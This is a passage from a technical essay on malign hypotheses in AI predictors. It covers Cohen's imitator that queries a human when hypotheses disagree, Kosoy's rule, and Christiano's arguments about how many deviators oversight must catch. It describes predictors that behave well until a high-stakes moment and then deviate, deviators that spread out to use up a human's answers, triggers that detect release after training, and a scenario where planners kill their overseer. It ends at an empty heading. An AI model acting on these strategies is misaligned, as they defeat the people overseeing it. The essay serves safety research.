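P(it is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w

With w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, this is 0.9. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains the reason with a share whose price is 1 divided by the current weight of the true hypothesis. On average this price never rises, so nobody can expect to profit by holding the share. The price starts at 100 and reaches 1,000 if the weight falls to 0.001. If the chance of that ever happening were more than one in ten, buying the share and waiting would be profitable on average. Because this limit applies however long the wait, M can't get around it by waiting.

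An imitator that always asked would also be safe, so Theorem 1 limits the queries. If q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on are the probabilities of a query at each step, and A is the number of possible actions, then

expected value of (q₁³ + q₂³ + q₃³ + …) ≤ A × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

For two actions and the same w and α, the right-hand side is 2 × 10⁹ × 2,412, or about 4.8 × 10¹². The engineers' stream has about a million predictions, so the imitator could ask at every prediction and stay far below this limit.

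The theorem means that the probability of a query must approach zero, but queries may still continue forever. If the probability at step n were 1/n, the cubes of the probabilities would add up to about 1.2, but the expected number of queries would keep growing, reaching about 14 after a million steps.

A smaller α reduces the chance of losing the true hypothesis but raises the limit on queries. Lowering α from 0.001 to 0.000001 reduces that chance from 10% to 0.01%, but raises the limit to 4.8 × 10²¹ queries. Since α has to be smaller than w, the limit effectively grows with the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved.

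They suggest starting with a run of queries and treating the resulting weights as the prior. This raises w quickly if many hypotheses make early mistakes. But it can't separate H from an M that has not yet deviated. If M is ten bits ahead of H, H's share can't rise above about one in 1,025, however long the training lasts.

Theorem 5 is about what happens in the world. Take any bad event that could occur within the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator made every decision. Write s for the limit in Theorem 1, and let X be the cube root of t²s ÷ 27p. Then the probability that the event happens under the imitator, with the true hypothesis in the top set throughout, is at most

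t²s ÷ [27 × (ln X − ln ln(1 + X))³]

Events that are sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. As p shrinks toward zero, so does the limit, though very slowly. To get the event's total probability, one must add the α/w chance that the true hypothesis drops out, which is 10% in the example.

With the numbers above, the formula gives a bound below 1 only if p is below about 10⁻⁷³⁰⁰, even for a single step. The table gives a far better guarantee for one decision, because the probability can at most double. Over many decisions, these factors multiply. If the query probabilities add up to at most 10 however events unfold, any bad event becomes at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. Theorem 5 is much weaker because Theorem 1 limits only the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities.

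The last two theorems also require what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, meaning that an action has the same effects whether the imitator or the demonstrator takes it. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 post that announced the algorithm, pointed out that "the user takes the action" and "the AI takes the action" are physically different events, so an attacker might find a way to exploit the difference.

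### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tried the algorithm on a toy problem. An employee of a travel agency recommends restaurants to three clients. For each recommendation, the employee answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The employee says yes to each question with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. There are therefore twelve unknown probabilities and 3¹² (about half a million) possible models of the employee.

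A client leaves once the recommendations make some other set of probabilities more than 100 times as likely as the right set. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after a single recommendation of a restaurant without one.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 queries in 2¹⁵ steps, over 20 runs with different random seeds, and no client ever left. Clients ask for a recommendation in three eighths of the steps, or about 12,300 times, so the imitator made a query for about 4% of the requests.

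At step 1,000 of one run, the best-supported model assigned a 22% probability to a particular recommendation for the second client. Other models in the top set assigned it between 11% and 44%, and the imitator used the lowest value, 11%.

In this setting, Theorem 1 allows the cubes to add up to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so it can't be used to estimate how many queries the imitator needs. But the experiment doesn't test the algorithm against anything like M, because every model uses the same probabilities from beginning to end and so can't behave well for 30,000 steps and then deviate.

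### A simpler rule for predictable demonstrators

Kosoy sketched another rule in the comments on the 2021 post. It covers demonstrators who choose between 0 and 1 and hypotheses that predict each choice with certainty. The designers need a lower bound, δ, on the weight of the true hypothesis and an upper bound, ε, on the total prior weight of all malign hypotheses. At the start, they discard every hypothesis with weight below δ.

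At each step, let p₀ be the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p₁ the weight of those that predict 1. The predictor outputs 0 if p₀ is greater than p₁ + ε or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 1. It outputs 1 if p₁ is greater than p₀ + ε or if no surviving hypothesis predicts 0. Otherwise it asks. If one side leads by more than ε, it would still lead without the malign hypotheses, so they can't have determined the answer.

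Suppose H starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the malign hypotheses with 2⁻⁹⁰ in total, and the designers set δ and ε to these values. While the remaining weight is much more than ε, the predictor asks only when the two sides have almost equal weight, so each query eliminates about half of it, which can happen about 90 times. After that, each query eliminates at least one hypothesis, and roughly a thousand can remain. The total is around 1,100 queries, or in general about log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ. Christiano agreed that this settles the question for demonstrators of this kind if ε/δ isn't astronomically large, but he thinks it may well be.

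If only H and a single M with all the malign weight are left at the critical prediction, M leads by slightly less than ε, so the predictor asks and the answer eliminates M. But the designers have little room for error. If M had started with a weight of 2⁻⁸⁹, one bit more than they allowed for, its lead would exceed ε and the predictor would follow it without asking. If H's program were one bit longer than they assumed, they would have discarded H at the start.

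Kosoy also assumes that a predictor without malign hypotheses is safe, and that asking never makes a safe situation unsafe. Kosoy found the first assumption plausible but wanted a formal justification for it. According to another comment in the thread, it might fail because a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different, harmless hypothesis. Kosoy said the second assumption "can and should be questioned".

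### What the method needs

Cohen and colleagues accept that realizability will often fail, because no computer model of a person is exactly right. They think a good approximation would plausibly be enough, but they haven't proved it. M might approximate the demonstrator slightly better than H does. If M gains a hundredth of a bit on H per query, it is ten bits further ahead after a thousand queries. H may then drop out of the top set before M deviates.

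The designers also have to choose α, preferably a few orders of magnitude below w. Cohen and colleagues can't offer general guidance on estimating w. If α is too large, H can drop out of the top set, and the imitator may then follow M without asking. If α is too small, the set fills up with poor hypotheses and the imitator asks about everything.

Finally, the method needs a demonstrator who can answer in time. The engineers can wait for their audit, but a car approaching a junction can't stop the traffic while it waits for an answer. Christiano raised the related worry that many well-behaved systems might all stop and wait at the same moment.

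For some questions, there is nobody to ask. In Matolcsi's story, no one can say how the president will feel in ten years about a war. An imitator would have to predict something else, such as what a trusted adviser would recommend today. The adviser can answer that, but the imitator would then repeat the adviser's mistakes.

### When one mistake can't be undone

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) later addressed some of these difficulties in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, which uses no prior weights. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to make the product of these probabilities nearly as high as a mentor's. A low average chance of catastrophe per action isn't good enough, because the total chance can still be high.

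They first prove that this is impossible in general. Any learner whose share of queries falls to zero does arbitrarily badly in the worst case, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their construction divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, and a query in one section gives no information about the others. With 10,000 sections, a wrong action might carry an average risk of one in 40,000. A learner that guesses wrong in 500,000 of a million decisions would have about a four in a million chance of surviving.

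The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a sufficiently simple known class and what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. It mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm, but asks the mentor whenever the situation is too far from those where the mentor chose the action it is about to take. This limits in advance the harm each mistake can do. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million decisions take about 100,000 queries if one number describes each situation. With ten numbers, they take about 720,000, and the limit on the extra risk of catastrophe is still around one half.

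Avoiding a single irreversible error depends on that assumption about similar situations. Plaut and colleagues show that without it, when any departure from the mentor can be fatal, the learner would have to make no mistakes at all, which is impossible even for some simple classes. The critical program might also look much like a thousand routine ones, and then the learner wouldn't ask because it would see nothing unfamiliar. The imitator would still ask, because H and M disagree.

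*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to learners that also have to earn rewards, in a world that never resets. It compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Many earlier guarantees compare the two only from wherever the learner has ended up, so a learner that has ruined everything can still count as successful. Under the new measure, a 1% chance of ruin at the start reduces expected future reward by 1%. Ruin ten steps before the end loses at most ten steps of reward, so the measure gives little weight to a deviation that M saves for near the end of the stream. The guarantee on the product of probabilities is the relevant one for late catastrophes, and the same algorithm satisfies it.

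A different line of work blocks dangerous actions directly. Bengio and colleagues use the same top set of hypotheses as the imitator, and take the highest probability of harm that any of them assigns to an action. If α is less than w times the acceptable chance of failure, the chance that this estimate ever falls below the true risk is within that acceptable level. With w = 0.01 and a 5% acceptable chance of failure, α must be below 0.0005.

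This guarantee covers the first dangerous action, so it suits irreversible errors well. If M assigns the harmful program a low risk, H's estimate is still the highest, and the program stays off. But M can now block harmless programs more easily. When α is 0.001, a weight of 0.1% is enough to put M in the top set, and under a 1% limit on risk, M can then block a program with an estimate slightly above 1%.

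Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the open problems, and it was severe in their experiment. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. The safeguard rejected almost every action when α was close to 0 and let through many dangerous ones when α was close to 1. In between, it did about as well as averaging the hypotheses' estimates of harm, sometimes slightly better or worse.

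In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training one predictor to approximate the Bayesian mixture. A safeguard withholds any answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training rewards that.

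The argument leaves out harms that a single mistaken prediction could easily cause, and it assumes that withholding an answer is safe. It also measures danger by the probabilities of the ideal mixture, so if M has most of the weight in that mixture, a predictor that reproduces M's deviation can count as safe. Bengio and colleagues assume a neutral prior and expect mechanisms that could support such harm to be rare under it. Christiano argues that they may not be rare, at least under the universal prior.

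## How many deviators there are, and whether queries run out

Christiano's doubt matters for Cohen's imitator too. As long as H stays in the top set, the imitator responds to a deviation by asking the demonstrator, but deviations at different moments need separate queries. A demonstrator could answer a thousand of them, but not 2¹⁰⁰. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano and Cohen argued about how many queries to expect.

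### A case where almost every decision needs a query

Christiano imagines N hypotheses about the demonstrator and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. One of the hypotheses, H, is always right. At one critical decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the other hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. At each remaining decision, a different one of them wrongly predicts that the right action would be catastrophic, while the rest agree with H.

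Suppose N = 4, the wrong hypotheses are X, Y and Z, and the third decision is critical. A hypothesis drops out as soon as a query shows it was wrong.

| Decision | H | X | Y | Z | How the remaining hypotheses divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | right | right | 3 to 1 |
| 2 | right | out | wrong | right | 2 to 1 |
| 3 (critical) | right | out | out | wrong | 1 to 1 |
| 4 | right | out | out | out | only H is left |

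At the first decision, X's prediction differs from the other three. X is wrong, so following the majority would have been fine. But if this had been the critical decision, H's prediction would have been the one that differed, and the split would still have been 3 to 1. The predictor can't distinguish the two situations, so it has to make a query. The same is true at the second and third decisions.

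Christiano concluded that the predictor must query at all N decisions. Cohen pointed out that queries remove some wrong hypotheses, but agreed that the number of queries grows in proportion to N. If the critical decision is equally likely to come at any point, the predictor makes 2.25 queries on average with four hypotheses, and slightly more than N/2 with N hypotheses. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, that is about 512 queries, although log₂(1/w) is only 10. A majority vote would make at most one error, but that error would be catastrophic.

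Christiano thinks the true hypothesis about a person probably has a prior weight w below 2^(−10¹⁴). If the number of queries grows as 1/w, it would have about 30 trillion digits. Even if it grows only as the logarithm of 1/w, it would be about a hundred trillion, so designers would first have to raise w by conditioning on other facts about the world.

### Wrong hypotheses that fail together

Cohen called the hard case "preposterous" as a picture of the real world, because wrong hypotheses rarely fail one at a time. If the first observation is a paragraph of Cohen's comment, for example, Cohen expects at least half of the hypotheses heavier than the true one to have predicted some other text, and these all drop out together. As long as hypotheses keep dropping out at this rate, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

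Queries may run out once the only hypotheses left are those able to predict correctly, some of which are waiting to deviate. Cohen isn't sure that this stage ever comes. If it does, the weight of these malign hypotheses relative to H matters, and the prior weight w no longer does. Suppose H started with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the capable malign hypotheses with 2⁻⹹⁰ in total. Once all other hypotheses are gone, H has about one part in 1,025 of the weight, so at most 1,024 malign hypotheses can be as heavy as H. Removing them takes at most 1,024 queries, which Cohen would find acceptable.

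Christiano answered that Cohen's theorem on queries doesn't contain this argument. If the method depends on wrong hypotheses failing together, somebody has to prove that they do. Cohen agreed, but thought it might be hard to do more than write the English argument in mathematical notation and call it "Assumption 2". The proof would have to show that H still has a reasonable share of the weight when only capable hypotheses remain. Preferably, it would also show that many of the remaining deviators deviate at the same moments.

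Christiano also asked how many queries it would take to make the imitator almost exactly as safe as the demonstrator. He expected that halving the permitted extra risk would at least double the number of queries. Cohen doubted that any method could do better than doubling, and he had not proved that this method does that well.

### How a short program becomes many deviators

Cohen noticed that a large malign weight isn't a problem in itself. The number of queries depends on how many separate deviators there are. If M alone has a thousand times the weight of H, it still deviates only once, and one query is enough to stop it.

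Christiano replied that a large advantage in weight implies many deviators. Suppose M's program is 100 bits shorter than H's. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to add 100 bits to M's program, and each resulting program is as long as H's. That gives about 10³⁰ malign hypotheses, each with as much weight as H. At a billion queries a second, asking about them one by one would take 40 trillion years. Christiano said the added bits could be garbage or do something useful, and Cohen accepted the point.

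If the added bits are garbage, all these programs behave exactly like M and deviate at the same moment, so one query removes them all. To produce more queries, the added bits have to affect when the program deviates. Twenty bits are enough to specify any position in the engineers' stream of a million predictions, so there could be a different version of M for each position, all still 80 bits ahead of H. Most of these versions would deviate at a routine prediction, where little is at stake, but the imitator would still have to query. For H to stay in the top set, α would have to be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

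Cohen also objected that, by Christiano's reasoning, if a malign hypothesis can outweigh the truth on data from the true source, then another should outweigh that malign hypothesis on data it generates, and so on forever. Christiano saw no reason for this to happen twice, because the original malign hypothesis wins by replacing a bad prior with a better one. But he thought different malign hypotheses might lead after different amounts of data, for example one after a billion observations and another after a trillion. In that case, new deviators could keep appearing as long as the data stream continued.

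### Crowded moments

If a thousand malign hypotheses deviate at the same audit, one query removes them all. Cohen expects many deviations to coincide because some decisions are much more important than others. Agents with opposing goals could still choose the same moment, differing only in which false prediction they made.

The malign hypotheses as a group would do better to spread their deviations across different decisions and use up the demonstrator's answers. Cohen describes spreading out as a public good. A hypothesis that deviates on a minor decision uses up one answer, but drops out of the mixture before it can benefit.

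Christiano objected that a crowded moment is a bad time to deviate if the imitator is almost certain to query then. If the chance of a query is 99.99% at the most important decision and 50% at a quieter one, the important decision is the better target only if it is worth more than 5,000 times as much. Cohen compared the deviators to firms that compete until none of them makes a profit. Christiano answered that there are more countries to sell in than firms, so if one country is so crowded that no firm makes money there, some should go elsewhere.

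Cohen thought that differences in importance could still outweigh the higher risk, and wasn't sure that crowding raises the risk at all. Under the imitator's rule, crowding may not raise it much, because a single deviator in the top set already makes a query very likely and a thousand more at the same moment add little. Avoiding the crowd therefore helps a deviator little, but the deviator also has little chance of success anywhere while H is in the top set.

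### The billionth-best opportunity

Christiano then argued from the total number of queries. Suppose the designers are willing to make three queries and face four competent deviators, whose four best opportunities would allow damage of 100, 50, 20 and 10. Three queries can't cover all four opportunities, so some deviator can do damage of at least 10. With a billion queries against a billion competent deviators, the designers should expect at least about as much damage as the billionth-best opportunity allows.

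The imitator asks at random, so the deviators can't know exactly where the queries will fall. Christiano adjusts for this by supposing there are two billion deviators. Among the two billion best opportunities, some must have at most a one-half chance of being queried. The expected loss is then at least half of what the two-billionth-best opportunity is worth.

How bad this is depends on how quickly the stakes fall from one opportunity to the next. If the second-best opportunity is worth half as much as the best, the third-best a third as much, and so on, then the billionth-best is worth a billionth as much. But if a billion decisions could each cause an irreversible catastrophe, the designers lose everything. The engineers' stream has about a million predictions, so a billion queries would cover all of it.

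Cohen argued that designers don't have to guess where to spend their queries, because the deviators deviate first and the imitator then asks wherever they disagree with H. A deviator that accounts for this can still make a small gain. For example, if the auditor would run a certain program half the time and M predicts "run" with certainty, the chance that the program runs, with or without a query, rises from 50% to 75%. But M is ruled out if the auditor ever answers "leave".

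The deviator could instead wait for other deviators to trigger so many queries that the demonstrator loses patience, hoping that the designers will quietly raise α after the billionth query. Cohen compares those other deviators to front-line soldiers who die so that the ones behind them can win, and doubts that any would volunteer to go first.

Christiano counts total queries, while Cohen cares about the share of decisions that need one. A billion queries spread over a trillion decisions is one query per thousand decisions, which may be worthwhile even if the queries never stop. But if the designers have a fixed limit and stop asking when they reach it, Cohen's protection no longer applies after that point.

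Christiano said his argument wasn't fully formal. To complete it, he would have to show that there are so many competent deviators that no single one has much effect on when the imitator queries. That looks difficult for Cohen's imitator, because one deviator with a lot of weight can trigger a query by itself.

### Deviators that act together

Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, asked why the malign hypotheses couldn't coordinate. Cohen replied that they never interact and each gets only one chance. If two of them cooperate by spreading out their deviations, an uncooperative third benefits just as much. Hypotheses like the third certainly exist in the mixture, because anyone can write one down.

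Hubinger answered that one can also write down hypotheses that cooperate, and that these should eventually win out. Cohen objected that specifying cooperators takes extra bits if they don't arise naturally in simple universes. Cohen also objected that cooperators would have to gain more from cooperation than the freeloaders do, whereas with fruit on public trees, people who wait for it to ripen lose it to those who pick it early.

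Hubinger then described a different scenario, in which the malign hypotheses all predict exactly as H does until H drops out of the top set, and then deviate together, with no limit on the damage. Cohen said that H never drops out if α is low enough, and that if α is too high, it drops out soon.

Koen Holtman, another commenter, worked through an example with ten billion equally weighted hypotheses. One is H, and each of the others contains a planner with a different goal. The demonstrator has a hammer and will smash the system if it misbehaves, so the planners all behave. One day the demonstrator is distracted, and all the planners choose to kill the demonstrator. They make the same choice without having agreed on it, because removing the person with the hammer is useful for almost any goal.

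With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000 of these hypotheses. If ties are broken at random, H has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them, so the imitator almost certainly kills the demonstrator without asking. With α = 10⁻¹¹, the top set holds all ten billion hypotheses, including H, so the imitator asks. A coordinated deviation therefore takes only one query if α is low enough.

Holtman added that a dead demonstrator gives no answers. If the imitator treats the silence as evidence, it rules out every hypothesis that predicted an answer and ends up modeling the demonstrator as someone who had always intended to be killed.

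A commenter named Ofer suggested that malign hypotheses might help each other because their goals partly overlap. One might prefer to let another take control if its own chance were only 0.1% and the designers would otherwise end the experiment. Cohen thought this possible but uncommon, because a world run by another malign hypothesis would probably contain almost nothing that the first one values. Giving up a 0.1% chance of taking control to use up one query may also raise another deviator's chance by only a billionth, in which case the hypothesis would have to value the other's success a million times as much as its own to make the sacrifice.

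### Is the ratio bounded?

In Kosoy's rule for predictable demonstrators, the number of queries depends mainly on ε/δ, the ratio of the malign hypotheses' maximum possible weight to the true hypothesis's minimum possible weight. Christiano expects that for demonstrators who act partly at random, the limit on queries would grow with the square of ε/δ, because deviators could make small changes to the probabilities. A ratio of 1,024 would then allow about a million queries, one for each prediction in the engineers' stream.

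Christiano gives significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. Kosoy at first thought that such a ratio would mean we probably live in a malign simulation, in which case we would have bigger problems than AI. Christiano answered that the simplest program that predicts well may work by considering which parts of reality are important to predict, even if reality itself doesn't work that way. Kosoy later withdrew the claim and agreed that a simulation hypothesis can save many bits by explaining why the predictor is in a position worth attacking. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy said the saving might be a hundred bits.

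Kosoy proposed changing the prior to remove this advantage. Each hypothesis would combine a program drawn from the universal prior with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a table of rules for moving between them. The program plays the role of physics and may be very slow. The automaton turns the program's output into the predictor's observations. The prior often makes the automaton very large and fills in its table at random. Kosoy argues that the agents would then gain nothing from a simple readout rule, because the prior already allows every hypothesis a large automaton for its readout.

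Christiano had tried something similar and had trouble with giant universes that run every possible computation. A hypothesis could use such a universe as its physics and use the readout to pick out a particular computation, avoiding the usual penalty for program length. Kosoy replied that this still carries a penalty, because a random table is unlikely to contain the right rules. By Kosoy's rough formula, picking out a 100-bit program with a machine of a million states would take about 2,000 bits.

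Christiano still worried that attackers could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior, such as a poor choice of programming language or a failure to make the anthropic update. He would prefer a predictor that takes into account whatever the agents inside its hypotheses have noticed, including that certain decisions are more important. Kosoy didn't understand how this would work, and was more optimistic about fixing the prior. A flaw that favors certain universes also favors attackers who evolved in them. Those attackers would tend to share the bias and look for targets in universes like their own, so they would often miss ours.

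To settle the matter in Kosoy's favor, someone would have to prove that ε/δ stays small under the new prior. Kosoy hoped to prove the related claim that two predictors in the same universe with roughly the same information would reach similar conclusions. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy conjectured a similar result for infra-Bayesian physicalism, modeled on Robert Aumann's theorem that people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree. If this is true, an AI could no longer conclude that it was in a simulation while its user, looking at the same evidence from elsewhere, concluded the opposite. But agreement alone wouldn't limit ε/δ, because the AI and its user could both be wrong.

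## Whether the argument carries over to trained neural networks

A proof that ε/δ stays small would apply only to predictors that keep a weight for every hypothesis. A trained neural network keeps no list of weighted hypotheses. It is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, often billions of them. During training, gradient descent compares the network's prediction with what came next, then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have given the true outcome more probability. To see whether M could predict honestly inside such a network and then deviate, we need a counterpart to M's posterior weight.

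### A network with a dial

Imagine a network with two parts, one that predicts as H does and one that predicts as M does, and a dial g that sets how much M's part counts:

p = g × m + (1 − g) × h

Here m and h are the probabilities that M's part and H's part gave to what happened, and p is the network's own probability. So far this is an ordinary mixture in which M's share is g, but training moves the dial in a different way. Bayes's rule changes the natural logarithm of M's odds against H by

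ln(m ÷ h)

If a single parameter sets those log odds, one step of gradient descent changes them by

r × g × (1 − g) × (m − h) ÷ p

where r is the learning rate, a small number that the developers choose.

Both changes are zero when m equals h, so M's share stays the same as long as M predicts what H predicts. When M deviates, Bayes's rule changes the share far more than gradient descent does. In the earlier example, Bayes's rule cut M's share from 0.9 to less than 0.01, whereas one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 cuts it only to 0.899.

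M could therefore deviate many times. Suppose M starts with 99.9% of the dial and keeps giving harmful programs a 99.9% chance of being harmless, while H gives them 5%. If the network takes one training step after each audit, the engineers will run about 320 harmful programs before the network's forecasts fall below their 99% threshold, compared with one if they had used the mixture.

This makes training look weaker than it is, because gradient descent also changes the two parts. In a mixture, M's program is fixed, and Bayes's rule can change only its weight. In the network, the step that turns the dial also pushes M's part toward the true answer. If both parts gave 70% to what happened on a routine prediction, the dial stays still, but the step still changes both parts so that they would have given it a higher probability. M's part can therefore predict honestly without losing influence,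 but training keeps changing it until the high-stakes prediction.

### After training stops

Once the developers freeze the parameters and release the network, a false prediction no longer leads to correction. If the engineers use a frozen network to forecast their audits, the verdicts don't change its parameters, so M could falsify every important forecast without penalty. The limits on total error don't apply either, since they all depend on updating. Only people can stop M, by noticing the errors and withdrawing the network, or by training it again on the verdicts.

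Freezing also changes what M has to recognize. In the mixture, M could raise at most about one false alarm per million routine predictions without losing too much weight. In a frozen network, a false alarm doesn't reduce M's weight, and the main difficulty is telling whether training has ended. M might be able to tell from a simple feature shared by all later use, such as a date after the last one in the training data. Developers who thought of this particular trigger could test for it by putting later dates into the training data.

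Every copy of a released network has the same parameters, so a trigger that works in one copy works in all of them. If a thousand companies each consult a copy about similar decisions, comparing the copies' answers won't reveal the trigger.

A frozen network can still respond to evidence within a conversation. If the engineers paste the last ten verdicts into its input, its forecasts may improve, but only while the verdicts remain there.

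### A search for one good hypothesis

Most networks have no separate part for H. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano compared searching for a neural network to searching for the single hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. He expects efficient algorithms in general to run one hypothesis most of the time. On this view, posterior weight affects which network the search finds but has no further role once that network is making predictions.

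A search that returns a single hypothesis can be better for the engineers when a program is harmless, but worse when it is harmful. With a mixture, they reject a harmless program if M has 1% of the weight, whereas M has no influence if a search returns H. For the engineers to run a harmful program, M must outweigh H by nearly seven bits in the mixture, but any lead is enough in a search for the best hypothesis. If the search is noisy and picks H or M in proportion to their weights, then at equal weights the engineers have a 50% chance of relying entirely on M, whereas with the mixture they would not run the harmful program.

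Evan Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but he expects most of the danger to come from the ways it isn't Bayesian. Gradient descent searches locally, improving one network by small steps, and lacks the error limits that a mixture has. Kosoy sees no sharp line between gradient descent and Bayesian prediction. In Kosoy's view, any effective learning algorithm approximates Bayesian prediction, in the sense that it needs only a reasonable amount of data to do well compared with some rich prior. The remaining work is to prove this for particular algorithms and to add a safeguard that responds to uncertainty.

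Local search may offer some protection against the original kind of malign hypothesis. A program that simulates another universe predicts nothing useful until the physics, the starting state and the readout rule are all in place. Gradient descent would have to build such a program through small changes that each improve the predictions, and it is hard to see what the early changes would be.

However, the advantage that Kosoy traces to bridge rules also arises outside the universal prior. Any learner that favors simple explanations and models only its own observations has to connect a universe to those observations, so a network with a strong enough bias toward simplicity could be vulnerable too.

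*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* gives an argument that does not depend on where the malign agents come from. A rich space of networks contains some malign ones, and some of those score very well. A powerful search keeps only networks that score very well, so there is some chance that it returns a malign one. The essay argues that this applies to networks trained to predict text, not only to those trained to pursue rewards, because nobody has a way to rule out malign networks in either case. The lack of proof is a fair point, but it does not show how large the chance is.

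Cohen's method of asking when hypotheses disagree would need several networks to compare. The essay estimates that if one training run in ten gives a safe network, around ten networks are needed for a high chance of including a safe one, so every prediction takes about ten times as much computation. If the runs were independent, ten networks would include a safe one 65% of the time, and 29 would do so 95% of the time. But the runs are probably far from independent. Hubinger pointed to evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and more so as they get larger. If all the networks contain the same M, adding more of them does not make the method safer.

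In a comment thread, Kosoy suggested several ways to get more variety, such as starting from different random parameters or adding noise to the training. Another was to train a second network to make the opposite prediction and see how much harder that is. If a network that predicts "harmful" is just as easy to train as one that predicts "harmless", the engineers have a reason to wait for the audit. No experiments supported these suggestions.

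### Too little computation for a universe

The universal prior does not penalize running time, but every step a network takes uses computing resources. Jessica Taylor nevertheless wrote in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* that the problem extends to convolutional networks large enough to simulate something like the Game of Life. These networks apply the same small set of parameters at every point of a grid, just as the Game of Life applies the same rule to every cell, and a few dozen parameters are enough to express that rule.

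This compactness depends on reusing parameters. Running a grid of a million cells for a thousand ticks takes a billion cell updates. A network needs only a few dozen parameters to do this if it reuses them for every cell and tick, but tens of billions if it reuses none, and training has to set each one correctly. Taylor reports Christiano's view that networks without such reuse are probably benign. Today's language models are in between, since they typically reuse parameters across the positions in a text but have separate ones for each layer.

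A thousand ticks is also far too short for intelligent life to evolve. A learner that penalizes running time would rule out simulations long enough for that, even if it could run them. One version of the speed prior adds a one-bit penalty for each doubling of running time. If simulating the agents' universe takes 10⁸⁰ times as long as an honest forecast, M's penalty is about 266 bits larger, many times the 30 to 40 bits that Xu thinks the agents gain by concentrating on important decisions.

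Taylor doubts that a penalty on running time solves the problem, because a hypothesis could reason about the aliens without simulating them. A short, fast program might estimate the probability that aliens control the data and predict accordingly. A commenter asked how such a program would work out what the aliens want to send without simulating them. This seems a serious difficulty if the false prediction has to be a particular message, but less so if the aliens' wishes are easy to guess.

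*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* adds that a limit on time can't exclude human-like intelligence, since a brain does about the same amount of work for each thing it says or does. M could also spread a long calculation over many predictions. If it has to crack a password before it can deviate, and this takes 2⁴⁰ steps, it needs only about a million steps for each of the engineers' 2²⁰ predictions. But it would have to store its intermediate results between predictions, and a network that computes every prediction afresh from the data can't do that unless it can leave notes in its own output.

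A malign network doesn't have to contain a universe, though. The essay notes that a network that predicts text by people with goals and plans has to represent goals and planning anyway. A part of the network with a goal of its own might then need few additional bits. This M's goal would concern our world, so the argument would no longer need civilizations that care about places they can never visit. But it would also lose the anthropic update, which was the reason for expecting M to be shorter than H. The additional bits would make M slightly longer than H, and someone who expects training to produce M must still explain why training would favor it.

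### A goal-directed part of an imitator

Cohen and Hutter write in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that Christiano considers his argument possibly correct, rather than likely correct, for the advanced AI systems people will eventually build. Cohen and Hutter think it fails because, as Cohen argued in 2021, a program could make the anthropic update directly, without any agents. Their paper is about networks trained to imitate people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a network that did would be a very poor imitation, whereas training favors good ones. They conclude that anyone who expects such a network to cause human extinction needs a careful argument for every step.

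M imitates well until the critical moment, so it remains unclear whether training would remove it. Cohen and Hutter therefore examine several stories in which part of the network takes control of the whole. One, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins with the idea that good prediction may require deciding what to think about next. A part of the network that makes those decisions to predict accurately might realize that it could predict even better if it controlled the world's resources.

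Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would have no reason to believe it can affect the world. It could use a narrow model, in which its choices affect only the current calculation, or a wide one, in which its choices are events in a computer on Earth. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that calculations don't affect their surroundings. The narrow model is simpler, so the part would use that one.

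Cohen and Hutter argue that the wide model takes extra bits even if the network already has a model of Earth, computers included, because that model contains only the choice that the part really makes. To compare options, the part also has to represent what would follow from choices it doesn't make, which requires a rule connecting those choices to the rest of the model. Cohen and Hutter don't estimate how many bits the rule takes. If the training data describe how people use the outputs of language models, the network may already contain much of that rule.

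Yudkowsky has also argued that a network that can simulate a person planning must itself be able to plan, and could use that ability for other ends. Cohen and Hutter distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. A network might work out which emails a person would send to get computers manufactured, but the computers won't be made unless someone sends the emails, and predicting the person gives the network no reason to send them.

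However, people may carry out the plan themselves. A commenter on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* imagines asking a network what Dr. Nefarious will do, when he knows that people will act on the answer. If the network predicts him accurately, he controls what they read. An honest forecast would then do the harm of Taylor's manipulative message, without any deviation. But Dr. Nefarious is human, and Cohen and Hutter argue in another context that no human can write a plan that actually takes over the world.

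### Whether training would remove a waiting M

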